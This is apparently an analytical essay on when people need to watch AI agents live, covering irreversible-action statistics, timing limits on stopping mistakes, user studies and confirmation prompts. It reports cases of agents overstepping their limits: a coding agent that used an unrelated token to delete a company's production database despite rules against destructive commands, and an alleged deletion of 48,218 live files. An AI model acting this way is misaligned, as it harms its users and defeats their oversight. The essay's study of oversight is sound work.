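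Anthropic's figure of 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 apparently irreversible calls, such as emails to customers, in a random sample of 998,481. But this is a share of individual calls, and people delegate whole errands, which can take many calls. If the train errand takes 60 calls, including one to pay, one to send and one to permanently delete, then 5% of the calls are irreversible, but the traveller faces three irreversible actions every time. If extra screenshots brought the errand to 120 calls, the share would fall to 2.5%, but the traveller would still face the same three irreversible actions.

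Anthropic couldn't link calls from its developer interface into sessions, so its data can't be used to calculate the share of errands that include an irreversible action. As a rough estimate, at 0.8% per call, errands of 50 calls would contain 0.4 irreversible calls on average. If these were scattered at random, 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%, of the errands would contain at least one. If no errand contained more than one, the share would be 40%. But they surely cluster, because an agent that answers customers sends one email after another while an agent that edits code may send none. Clustering would concentrate the irreversible actions in fewer errands.

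Waghmare and Sufi found the same gap for a broader category of actions when they replayed recorded agent runs. Their gate would have required approval for about 22% of the calls in ordinary runs, but about 85% of the successful runs contained at least one such call.

There are other reasons not to apply 0.8% to a computer-use agent. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the data behind Claude's classifications by hand. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Because the sample consists of calls, a coding run with hundreds of file edits counts for far more than a short errand that ends in a purchase. Software engineering makes up about half the sample and probably lowers the rate, since programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, but not by much. Even if every irreversible call came from the other half, the rate there would be only about 1.6%.

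Counting tools instead of calls gives a much larger share. Waghmare and Sufi label 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115, or 21%, in R4. But agents use some tools far more than others, and they mostly look things up. Zhai and colleagues estimate the number of compensable or irreversible actions in a run from the proportion of such tools available to the agent, which works only if the agent uses every tool about equally often.

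The 115 is also a draft figure. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI assistance and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that the AI had proposed in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. For tools the draft had placed in R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 for R1, R2 and R3. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, one stayed in R1.

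Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery, which can't be determined from a tool's name. If Sufi's ratings held in the same proportions for the whole list, about 31% of the tools would be in R4 instead of 21%. Neither number is well established, because one coauthor's assisted review is not an independent check.

### Irreversible does not mean serious

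If an agent texts "running late" to the wrong friend, nobody can take the message back, but the only effect is that the friend is puzzled for a moment. An administrator can reverse a settings change that takes a hospital's booking system offline with one click, but if the system is down for three hours first, patients may miss appointments, and restoring the setting won't undo that.

Anthropic's data contain a milder version of this contrast. Claude separately scored the risk of actions from 1 (no consequences) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. The reminders scored lower even though nobody can unsend one that people have read, while developers can often restore the previous version of an application. The scores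 are only rough comparisons.

Waghmare and Sufi distinguish reversibility from severity in principle, noting that a compensable action can still cause serious harm. But their classes don't completely separate the two. Any change to access, credentials or availability goes into R3, so the hospital's one-click setting would count as hard to recover. This is probably right in practice, since an agent should ask before changing such a setting, though mainly because of the possible harm rather than the difficulty of recovery.

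A gate based only on reversibility can also block ordinary requests. When Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service, it blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because these had effects outside the system. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the average score on retail tasks was 0.455 without the gate and 0.213 with it. They consider the blocked requests a plausible explanation for the drop.

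People also seem to find severity easier to judge than reversibility. Zhang and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators label recorded phone actions. The annotators chose the same reversibility category in 55.5% of cases and the same level of impact in 95.0%. The study defined impact by whether they would let an agent act alone, want to confirm first or prefer to do it themselves. Part of the gap must come from the number of options, five for reversibility and three for impact. Even so, designers deciding when to involve a person may get more consistent answers by asking users which actions they would want to confirm than which they could undo.

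## Whether a watcher can stop an action in time

The argument's third premise is that a person watching live can stop an irreversible mistake before its commit point. The ticket example assumed that the watcher succeeds half the time. How realistic that is depends partly on the watcher and partly on how long the mistake stays on screen.

### The timing condition

A watcher is in time only if

T > d + n + j + k

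T is the time from the first visible sign of the mistake to the commit point. The watcher needs d + n + j + k, where d is the delay of the stream, n is the time to notice the sign, j is the time to judge that something is wrong, and k is the time to press stop.

Suppose the agent on the train errand addresses the message with the arrival time to the wrong colleague, and the draft stays on the screen for 8 seconds before the agent clicks Send. The stream runs 1 second behind. The watcher takes 4 seconds to notice the name, 4 more to realize it's the wrong person, and 1 second to reach the stop button. That adds up to 10 seconds, so the watcher presses stop 2 seconds after the message is sent. Even with no delay in the stream, the watcher would be 1 second late.

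These figures are assumptions, and 8 seconds may be an overestimate. In the 2025 tests of Magentic-UI, the agent's actions and messages came about five seconds apart, so a draft that the agent typed in one step and sent in the next might be visible for only five seconds. A faster agent shortens T, but a person still needs about as long to read a name and think about it.

The watcher won't always take exactly 10 seconds, either. If they are equally likely to take any time from 6 to 14 seconds, they catch the 8-second draft at most a quarter of the time. In the earlier table, cutting the watcher's success rate from 50% to 25% doubled the break-even loss.

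The wrong date in the order form is much easier to catch, because it stays on the screen for a minute. A person who looks every 30 seconds sees it with at least 30 seconds left. Twenty looks of 5 seconds during a ten-minute run cost about 83 cents at 30 euros an hour, compared with 5 euros for watching throughout. If the person still catches half the errors, the benefit of 1.20 euros now exceeds the cost, though this ignores the cost of interrupting other work twenty times, which may well be larger. Looking every 30 seconds doesn't help with the 8-second draft.

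### When a mistake becomes visible

The table compares four mistakes for a watcher who needs 10 seconds. The times are illustrative.

| Mistake | First visible sign | Time before the commit point | Is the watcher in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in the order form | The date field | 60 seconds | Yes, if they recognise it |
| Message to the wrong colleague | The name above the draft | 8 seconds | No |
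| Click on the wrong button | The pointer reaching the button | Less than 1 second | No |
| Background call that deletes a file | None | None | No |

A watcher gets almost no warning before an agent clicks the wrong button. If the agent means to click "Save draft" but hits "Send" next to it, the page looks right until the click. Magentic-UI shows a text announcement before each action, which gives the watcher a little time to step in if the agent has chosen the wrong button. The announcement doesn't help if the agent has chosen the right button but misses it, because the text still describes the right action.

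Disclosures can be just as fast. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, according to its guide for developers. If an agent types a passport number into a form on the wrong site, the number already counts as sent when the watcher sees it on the screen, though the site's address may have given an earlier warning.

A background call is a request that a program sends straight to a service without opening a page or clicking anything, so a live view of the browser shows the same page before and after the call. A computer-use agent that can run scripts may be able to make such calls if its developer allows them.

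### What a viewer sees when an agent runs a script

Letting a model operate the screen through code can also reduce T to almost zero. The instructions in OpenAI's sample code tell the model to look at a screenshot before acting and to check the screen again "after a short group of actions".

Suppose a script selects the recipient, fills in the message, clicks Send and takes a screenshot. This might take half a second, since a script can put a whole message into a field at once, as OpenAI's sample code does with a visitor's name on a badge form. If the live view streams video, the watcher sees the draft flash past and then a sent message, but if it shows only the screenshots that go back to the model, the watcher sees an empty draft and then a sent message.

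When an agent acts through a script, its average pace overstates the time a watcher has to stop a mistake. The screen might stand still for 20 seconds while the model writes the script, and then all four actions happen at once. That averages one action every five seconds, but the whole wait comes before the mistake appears.

The stop button also has to interrupt a script that is already running, or it will prevent only the next one. OpenAI advises developers to support cancellation. Its Python example uses PyAutoGUI, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard, and tells the model to leave on the library's fail-safe, which aborts a script when the pointer reaches a corner of the screen. The fail-safe could help a watcher stop a script that clicks for a minute, but not one that finishes in half a second.

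A developer can give the watcher back some of the lost time by making the model fill in the draft and click Send in separate calls. The draft then stays on the screen while the model writes the second call. This slows the agent, and a few seconds may still not be enough for the watcher to stop the message.

### The PocketOS deletion

An incident from April 2026 shows how little information a watcher may have. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the data with a command instead of clicking through a website as a browser agent would.

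PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found mismatched login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. This required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave authority over the whole account, including the power to delete volumes.

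The agent then sent a single request to Railway's programming interface (API). Railway's system deleted the volume and the backups stored in it without requiring confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds. He had given the agent rules against destructive commands, but they didn't prevent this one.

Nine seconds is less than the 10 seconds the watcher needed in the message example, but it may not be the value of T, because Crane doesn't explain what the nine seconds cover. The agent had also searched for a token before it sent the request. Someone reading its steps who knew the task didn't call for a new token might have stopped it during the search.

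A watcher who noticed only the request itself would have found it hard to judge. The request contained a command to delete a volume and an identification code, but nothing that marked the volume as production data. When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action, but a person reading the same request could easily have made the same guess. They would have had to look up the identification code to find out, which probably takes longer than nine seconds.

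Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway could not yet say whether it could recover anything newer. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that months of data were lost. Techzine, which cites Computing, wrote that data from recent months could not be fully recovered.

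Later statements contradict this. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, two days after the deletion. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all of its data back. It explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

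PocketOS did recover its data, so the reports of permanent loss are out of date. The claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway, though Crane had good reason to object if the company was exaggerating. The recovery came too late for the Saturday, when drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

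A browser agent would probably have found it harder to do this damage. According to Abdelwahab, someone who deletes a volume through Railway's website has to confirm the deletion and then has 48 hours to undo it. A person watching a browser agent would have had a chance to stop it at the confirmation page and, if they missed that, two days to reverse the deletion. By 1 May, when Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) appeared, deletions through the API had the same 48-hour window.

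### A deletion that allegedly took 103 seconds

TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a second case, from September 2026, in which a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. This case is much less certain because it rests on the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared from the site. It also involved a coding agent and no browser.

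The developer had reportedly told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes eleven repair jobs, ten of which went smoothly. For the last, the agent had to clear out an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location on the computer. The cleanup followed them to the live files and deleted what was there, including the stored history the developer would have needed to restore the files.

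If the account is true, a watcher had far more than 10 seconds. Each file also had its own commit point, so even a late stop would have saved some files. If the pace was steady, the cleanup deleted about 470 live files a second, so a watcher who stopped it after 10 seconds would have lost about 4,700 and kept more than 43,000.

But the watcher would have needed a reason to press it. About 7,300 of the deletions were intended, so they would have expected to see files disappearing. To recognise the mistake, they would have had to know that some of the folders weren't really folders, or notice that the cleanup had gone on for too long. With this kind of error, j could easily be longer than 103 seconds.

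### Whether people watch at all

A watcher can stop an action in time only if they are watching as the agent works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day, in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw coding agents. The developers described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent and reviewing its output, but they rarely monitored it in real time. Most never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed.

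One developer concluded that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", and wrote detailed specifications instead. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Some developers noticed trouble without watching closely, because a run took unusually long or the conversation went on for too many turns. These cues can reveal an agent that has gradually gone wrong over half an hour, but they don't help stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

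Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't monitor the agents because they gave them small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. If so, their behaviour fits the argument that reversible work can wait for a final review, since programmers can usually discard a bad change. We can't tell from the interviews whether the same people would watch an agent spend their money. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as do the researchers.

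The interviews also do not show that developers never step in. Anthropic's data showed that users of Claude Code interrupt it for many reasons, but a person can interrupt an agent after only a glance or because it is taking too long.

The developers also had trouble getting an agent back on track during a run. One found that new instructions didn't work and had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. This matters less for an irreversible action, because stopping the agent is enough to prevent the harm, even if the work done so far is wasted.

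### What overseers noticed and missed

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested people who watched an agent as it worked. They built 16 websites for everyday tasks such as buying a product or subscribing to a video channel. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight, in a set-up modelled on Operator's watch mode. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

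The overseers watched recordings of Operator, so they could not affect what it did. They could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

In Tang and colleagues' table of results, participants did better as overseers on ten sites, equally well on four and worse on two. This is weaker than their written claim that supervision reduced participants' susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks. Each condition had roughly 10 to 12 people per site, so one or two participants account for some of the differences between conditions.

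Much of the improvement may also have come from Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it without an overseer, it avoided the manipulation on eleven sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. If the recordings showed similar behaviour, then on those eleven sites the overseer only had to leave the agent alone, and at least 90% of them avoided the manipulation on each. The five sites where Operator had stopped to ask were also the five where the overseers did worst:

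| What the site did | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected a harmful setting in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Worded a consent question confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pushed the user to communicate or disclose something | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised relevant information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Made optional registration look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The overseers were good at noticing when the agent did something unexpected. Several became suspicious and ended the task when it didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task often protected them even though they hadn't identified the manipulation. Stopping had no downside for them in the experiment, but someone who abandons a real ticket purchase still needs a ticket.

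They were worse at noticing anything outside the agent's path. Some looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one said of the others, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. So an overseer may not notice that the agent has picked the wrong product, even if the right one is on the screen for a minute.

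Participants found it tiring to follow two panels at once, one showing the agent's plan in text and the other its actions. Eight described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. In the timing condition, the two panels lengthen n and the missing reasons lengthen j. Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms, but they wanted to make hard-to-reverse financial decisions themselves.

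Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time passes. The study doesn't measure this decline in attention.

The simple average for the five sites in the table is 54%, close to the 50% assumed for the ticket. It is only a rough guide, because spotting a manipulative website is different from spotting an agent's mistake. It also leaves out the timing problem, since pausing the video stopped everything and gave the overseers as long as they wanted to think.

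The watcher's speed may not matter much when a wrong date is visible for a minute. If the watcher catches the mistake 54% of the time, the mistake has a 2% chance of occurring, and the watcher's attention costs 5 euros, watching breaks even when the mistake would cause a loss of about 460 euros. With the draft that is visible for 8 seconds, the same watcher is fast enough in only a quarter of cases. If recognition and speed are independent, the success rate falls to 13.5% and the break-even loss rises to about 1,850 euros.

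## What watching offers when mistakes can be undone

A person who is too slow to stop an agent from sending a message can still be useful during the rest of the task. They may see the agent searching in the wrong month, supply a fact it lacks, change their mind about what they want, or notice that a neat answer rests on a guess. These benefits exist even when every mistake can be undone. If one of them is worth the time spent watching, the argument's first premise is too strong, and so is the word "only" in its conclusion.

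### An error at minute 2 of a 40-minute run

Suppose a person asks a computer-use agent to put the prices of 38 hotels for three nights in May into a spreadsheet. At minute 2, the agent enters March instead of May. It then records one hotel a minute and finishes at minute 40. It books nothing, so the person can undo the mistake by deleting the spreadsheet.

If the person notices the mistake at minute 3 and corrects the month, the agent starts the list again and finishes at minute 41. If they notice at minute 40, it finishes at minute 78. Deleting the wrong prices takes a few seconds either way, but noticing late delays the correct ones by 37 minutes.

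Someone who has other work to do and needs the prices tomorrow loses almost nothing beyond the cost of running the agent twice. Someone who sits and waits loses 18.50 euros if their time is worth 30 euros an hour. Someone who has to choose a hotel in a meeting at minute 45 may lose much more. So the first premise can be true for one person and false for another, even when the error is the same and equally easy to repair.

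If lost time counts as irreversible, as a defender of the argument could reply, then every action is irreversible, because every action takes time. The word would then no longer help anyone decide what to watch.

The delay still doesn't justify watching the whole run. Forty minutes of attention costs 20 euros, which is more than the 18.50 euros at stake even if the agent were certain to make the mistake. A half-minute look at minute 3 costs 25 cents. If the person catches the wrong month half the time, the look pays for itself once the chance of such an error exceeds 2.7%, since 0.027 × 0.5 × 18.50 is about 0.25. (This again ignores the cost of interrupting other work.)

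The look is valuable because it comes early. If the agent can resume from the faulty step, an error at minute 35 leaves only five minutes of work to redo. Four of the 12 people in the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to go back to a step, change it and continue from there. But resuming saves only the work done before the error, which is two minutes in the hotel example.

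Runs this long are also unusual, at least in coding. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a median of about 20 seconds in logs from open-source developers. When a turn takes 45 seconds, waiting for the end wastes less than a minute, so the first premise is close to true.

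For long runs, software may be able to do some of the watching. *Wink* (2026) describes automated nudges that help coding agents recover when they misbehave, and tests them in a production environment serving thousands of developers. A nudge can help an agent that keeps repeating a failed step, but it probably can't supply the fact that the person is travelling in May if the request never mentioned a month.

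### Information that only the person has

People step in to supply missing context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of Claude Code interruptions. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The more experienced users also let every action run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for the newer users.

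Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. It also offers two other explanations, that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings pushed beginners toward approving each action. Those defaults have since changed for many users, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so the same measurement might give different results today.

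The 32% is a share of interruptions, not of turns. If new and experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, new users step in to give context or corrections on 1.6% of turns, and experienced users do so on 2.9%.

It is unclear whether those two or three interruptions would justify the time spent watching, because the data don't record how long users had been watching or what would have happened if they had waited. The data also don't distinguish interruptions that supplied information only the user had from ordinary corrections, and they leave out people who noticed a problem but let the agent finish anyway.

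Baumann and colleagues' data fill in part of this gap. Their dataset covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they responded with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. So they objected about ten times as often after the agent had stopped as while it was working. This fits the first premise fairly well, though with turns this short, "afterwards" often means 20 seconds later. (A language model classified the objections, and people who publish their logs may not be typical.)

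The agent can also stop to ask questions, which a person can answer without having watched it work. When Claude Code stopped by itself, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 12% to get missing credentials or access. According to Anthropic, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions were more common than questions, which appeared in about 3% of turns. If their figure is closer to the truth, users can't rely on an agent to ask whenever it lacks something.

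An agent that has misunderstood the task may also fail to detect that it needs to ask. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, who reported intervening when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than requested. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervision mentally demanding. The figure of 30 euros an hour may therefore understate the burden of watching.

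### Changing one's mind

Sometimes the agent does what the person asked, but the person no longer wants it. The first premise is about mistakes, so it doesn't cover this case. Neither does the formula for the value of watching, in which p is the chance that the agent makes a mistake.

In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart. Five participants expanded their original requests after seeing what was available, such as other items on the menu. Another asked for a comparison of several vendors when the restaurant's site had technical problems. These participants could hardly have included the new requests in their first instructions, because they thought of them in response to what the agent found.

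*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, in which developers rarely specified a task fully in advance and refined their requests as they went. Changing goals entirely seems to be much less common. Baumann and colleagues classified users as changing their goals partway through in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions.

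Changed requirements accounted for only 5% of interruptions in Anthropic's data, or between one turn in 400 and one in 220. People who change their minds apparently tend to wait for the agent to stop before telling it. Waiting wastes little time when the turn is short. But if an agent is running a 40-minute search for hotels in the city centre, a person who sees the first three prices and decides to stay in the suburbs can save most of that time by interrupting.

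### A good-looking process and a wrong answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study shows how often a person and an agent can together get a wrong result. The 12 participants worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with AI agents, but had never used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out attempts that timed out or hit technical errors.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong |
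|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Nothing here was irreversible, since the pizza task stopped at the cart. But several of the results looked fine. In the one wrong pizza attempt, the participant wanted garlic puffs and fries as well as pizza. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

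In most failed recipe attempts, the agent didn't scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Prices also varied by day, and those three differed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

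Watching had one clear success in the study. The agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment. Both then requested resident prices, but Magentic-UI couldn't provide them, so noticing the assumption in time was not enough to correct the result.

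The participants could see the browser live, and seven used this view in their checks. But with three tasks running at once, nobody could watch each one from start to finish, so the error rates don't measure how well an attentive watcher would do. Eight said they would want to do something else while the agent ran. Like the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, they did not see themselves as full-time watchers.

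Seeing more of the process can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the second study, 12 people (eight of them from the first) used three kinds of summary to judge answers from finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification.

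Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The comparison is rough, because each summary came with different tasks. But it suggests that someone who watches every step may still miss an error in the answer, since an agent can open the right page and read the wrong number.

### What an effect size of 0.65 means for 12 people

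For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, with links to the matching text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could check it using a web browser.

The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a small correction for small samples. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. The difference is 41 seconds and the spread is about 62, so g is −0.67 before the correction and −0.65 after it, negative because the new interface took less time. The paper treats 0.2 as a small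 effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence in a wrong answer they accepted (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals show which effects are reasonably compatible with the data, and with 12 people they are wide. The one for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have made anyone faster. The one for confidence only just excludes zero. The interface may also have improved or worsened accuracy by a meaningful amount, but the study was too small to tell.

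The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The two additional correct judgements came from accepting right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. When participants missed an error with the new interface, they were more confident that the answer was right.

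This matters because the first premise assumes the person finds the mistake at the end. Suppose the person with the hotel spreadsheet has the same 13-in-24 chance of noticing the wrong month, and that choosing a hotel from the March prices would cost 100 euros. If the agent has made the mistake, waiting until the end costs about 56 euros on average, compared with 18.50 euros if a final check always finds it. The half-minute look would be worthwhile once the error rate reached about 0.9%, instead of 2.7%.

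The study may overstate how often people miss errors when the task is their own. Participants were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, and someone planning a trip in May may be quicker to notice "March" at the top of a column. But several participants doubted they would check so carefully in everyday life.

### Live view or stored trace

An error that isn't visible in the final result is a reason to review how the agent produced it, but not by itself a reason to watch the agent work. The table applies this distinction to the errors from the first study. The last two columns are inferences from the paper's descriptions.

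| Error | What hid it | Where to find it afterwards | What a watcher would have to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item missing from the cart | A log listing three items | The cart, or a screenshot of it | The cart held only two items |
| Estimated youth price | A plausible total | The agent's text, if it mentions the estimate | The agent never found a price |
| Wrong residency | A plausible total | A screenshot of the unticked box | The agent left the box alone |
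| Missing recipes | A tidy list | A screenshot of the section heading | The agent never opened the section |

A good trace could reveal all four errors, and checking the finished cart would have been enough to catch the pizza error. Three of the four also require the watcher to notice something the agent didn't do, which a live view can't show.

A stored trace also has weaknesses. Magentic-UI took some screenshots before the page had finished loading, so the researchers replaced them by hand for the second study. Someone watching live might have seen the finished page a moment later. But the agent also cited text it had never scrolled to, which a live view of the browser wouldn't have shown either. One participant found it hard to go back to a point they had missed, and others found the trace long and repetitive.

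None of the three studies directly compared watching live with reviewing the trace afterwards. In the first, people looked at the live view or the trace whenever they liked. In the other two, the agent had already finished, so their results concern how best to present stored evidence. A fair comparison would give some people the live view and others the trace of the same runs, and count the errors each group found.

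The trace may be good at revealing a faulty process because people can study it at their own pace, whereas a live view moves on even if they haven't finished thinking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who found and fixed a hidden defect in an agent's code spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Finding and fixing a defect itself takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that patience was the cause.

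To stop wasted work, add information or change direction, the person has to act while the agent is still working. In the hotel example, where the agent entered the wrong month at minute 2, reading the trace at the end can't prevent the 37-minute delay.

### Checking one task after another

People's checking also changes from one task to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each did six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one that failed visibly, and one with a silent defect, which passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. For example, one billing program ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero.

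Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. About nine in ten did something beyond the compulsory check in both rounds, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, mainly because their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of this. Their confidence didn't become a better guide. It averaged 4.17 out of 5 on these tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second, and across both rounds participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect.

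People who often delegated work to AI were no better at finding defects than people who rarely did, whereas skill in Python, the language used in the tasks, made a clear difference. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often may have learned when to step in, but this result suggests that frequent use alone doesn't make people better at recognising hidden errors.

A visible failure seems to have made participants briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, and the paper describes the result as suggestive. Participants were also checking finished code, so the result may be different for live watching.

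If the pattern holds for watching, it is a problem for anyone who watches a reliable agent. An agent that picks the wrong date 2% of the time completes an average of 49 correct runs between mistakes, so a mistake usually comes after the watcher has had good reason to relax.

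## Confirmation before the action

With a confirmation step, the agent stops at the commit point and waits for the person to answer, so it needs their attention only then. If this works, it does most of what a watcher is supposed to do under the argument's third premise, and the person can do something else for the rest of the ten minutes.

### How the pause works

In a confirmation, software detects that the agent's next action is consequential, holds it, shows it to the person, waits for an answer, and then carries out or drops the action.

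Waiting for confirmation solves the timing problem with the misaddressed message, which stayed on the screen for 8 seconds when the watcher needed 10. If the agent has to hold the draft until somebody answers, the person can take as long as they need. The agent has to pause after filling in the message and before clicking Send, so here too the two steps have to be separate calls. If a single script does both and the prompt appears before it starts, the person has to approve code without seeing the finished message.

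The formula for the value of watching needs one more term. Let r be the chance that the prompt appears when it should, and let s now be the chance that the person refuses a wrong action when asked about it:

V = p × r × s × (H − h) − A

The 120-euro ticket example again assumes a 2% chance of a wrong date and a 50% chance that the person notices it. If the prompt appears 92% of the time, a figure OpenAI published for an early agent, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.92 × 0.5 × 120 = 1.10 euros per purchase. Reading the prompt for 15 seconds costs 12.5 cents at 30 euros an hour, so the net gain is about 98 cents, whereas watching had a net loss of 3.80 euros. The prompt breaks even when a wrong date would lose the person about 14 euros, compared with 500 euros for watching. If the interruption takes another minute of the person's work time, the break-even loss rises to about 68 euros, still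 well below the price of the ticket.

This calculation doesn't account for late answers. If the agent waits at the payment page while the person is in a meeting, the fare may go up or the train may sell out. The calculation also assumes that someone who sees only the confirmation prompt is as likely to notice the wrong date as someone who watched live and may have seen the agent pick it.

### Who decides when to ask

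OpenAI leaves much of this decision to the model that operates the browser. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to follow a confirmation policy, which tells it in writing which actions need approval. The model receives the policy as text along with its other instructions, so OpenAI can change it quickly, and developers who build on the model can write their own.

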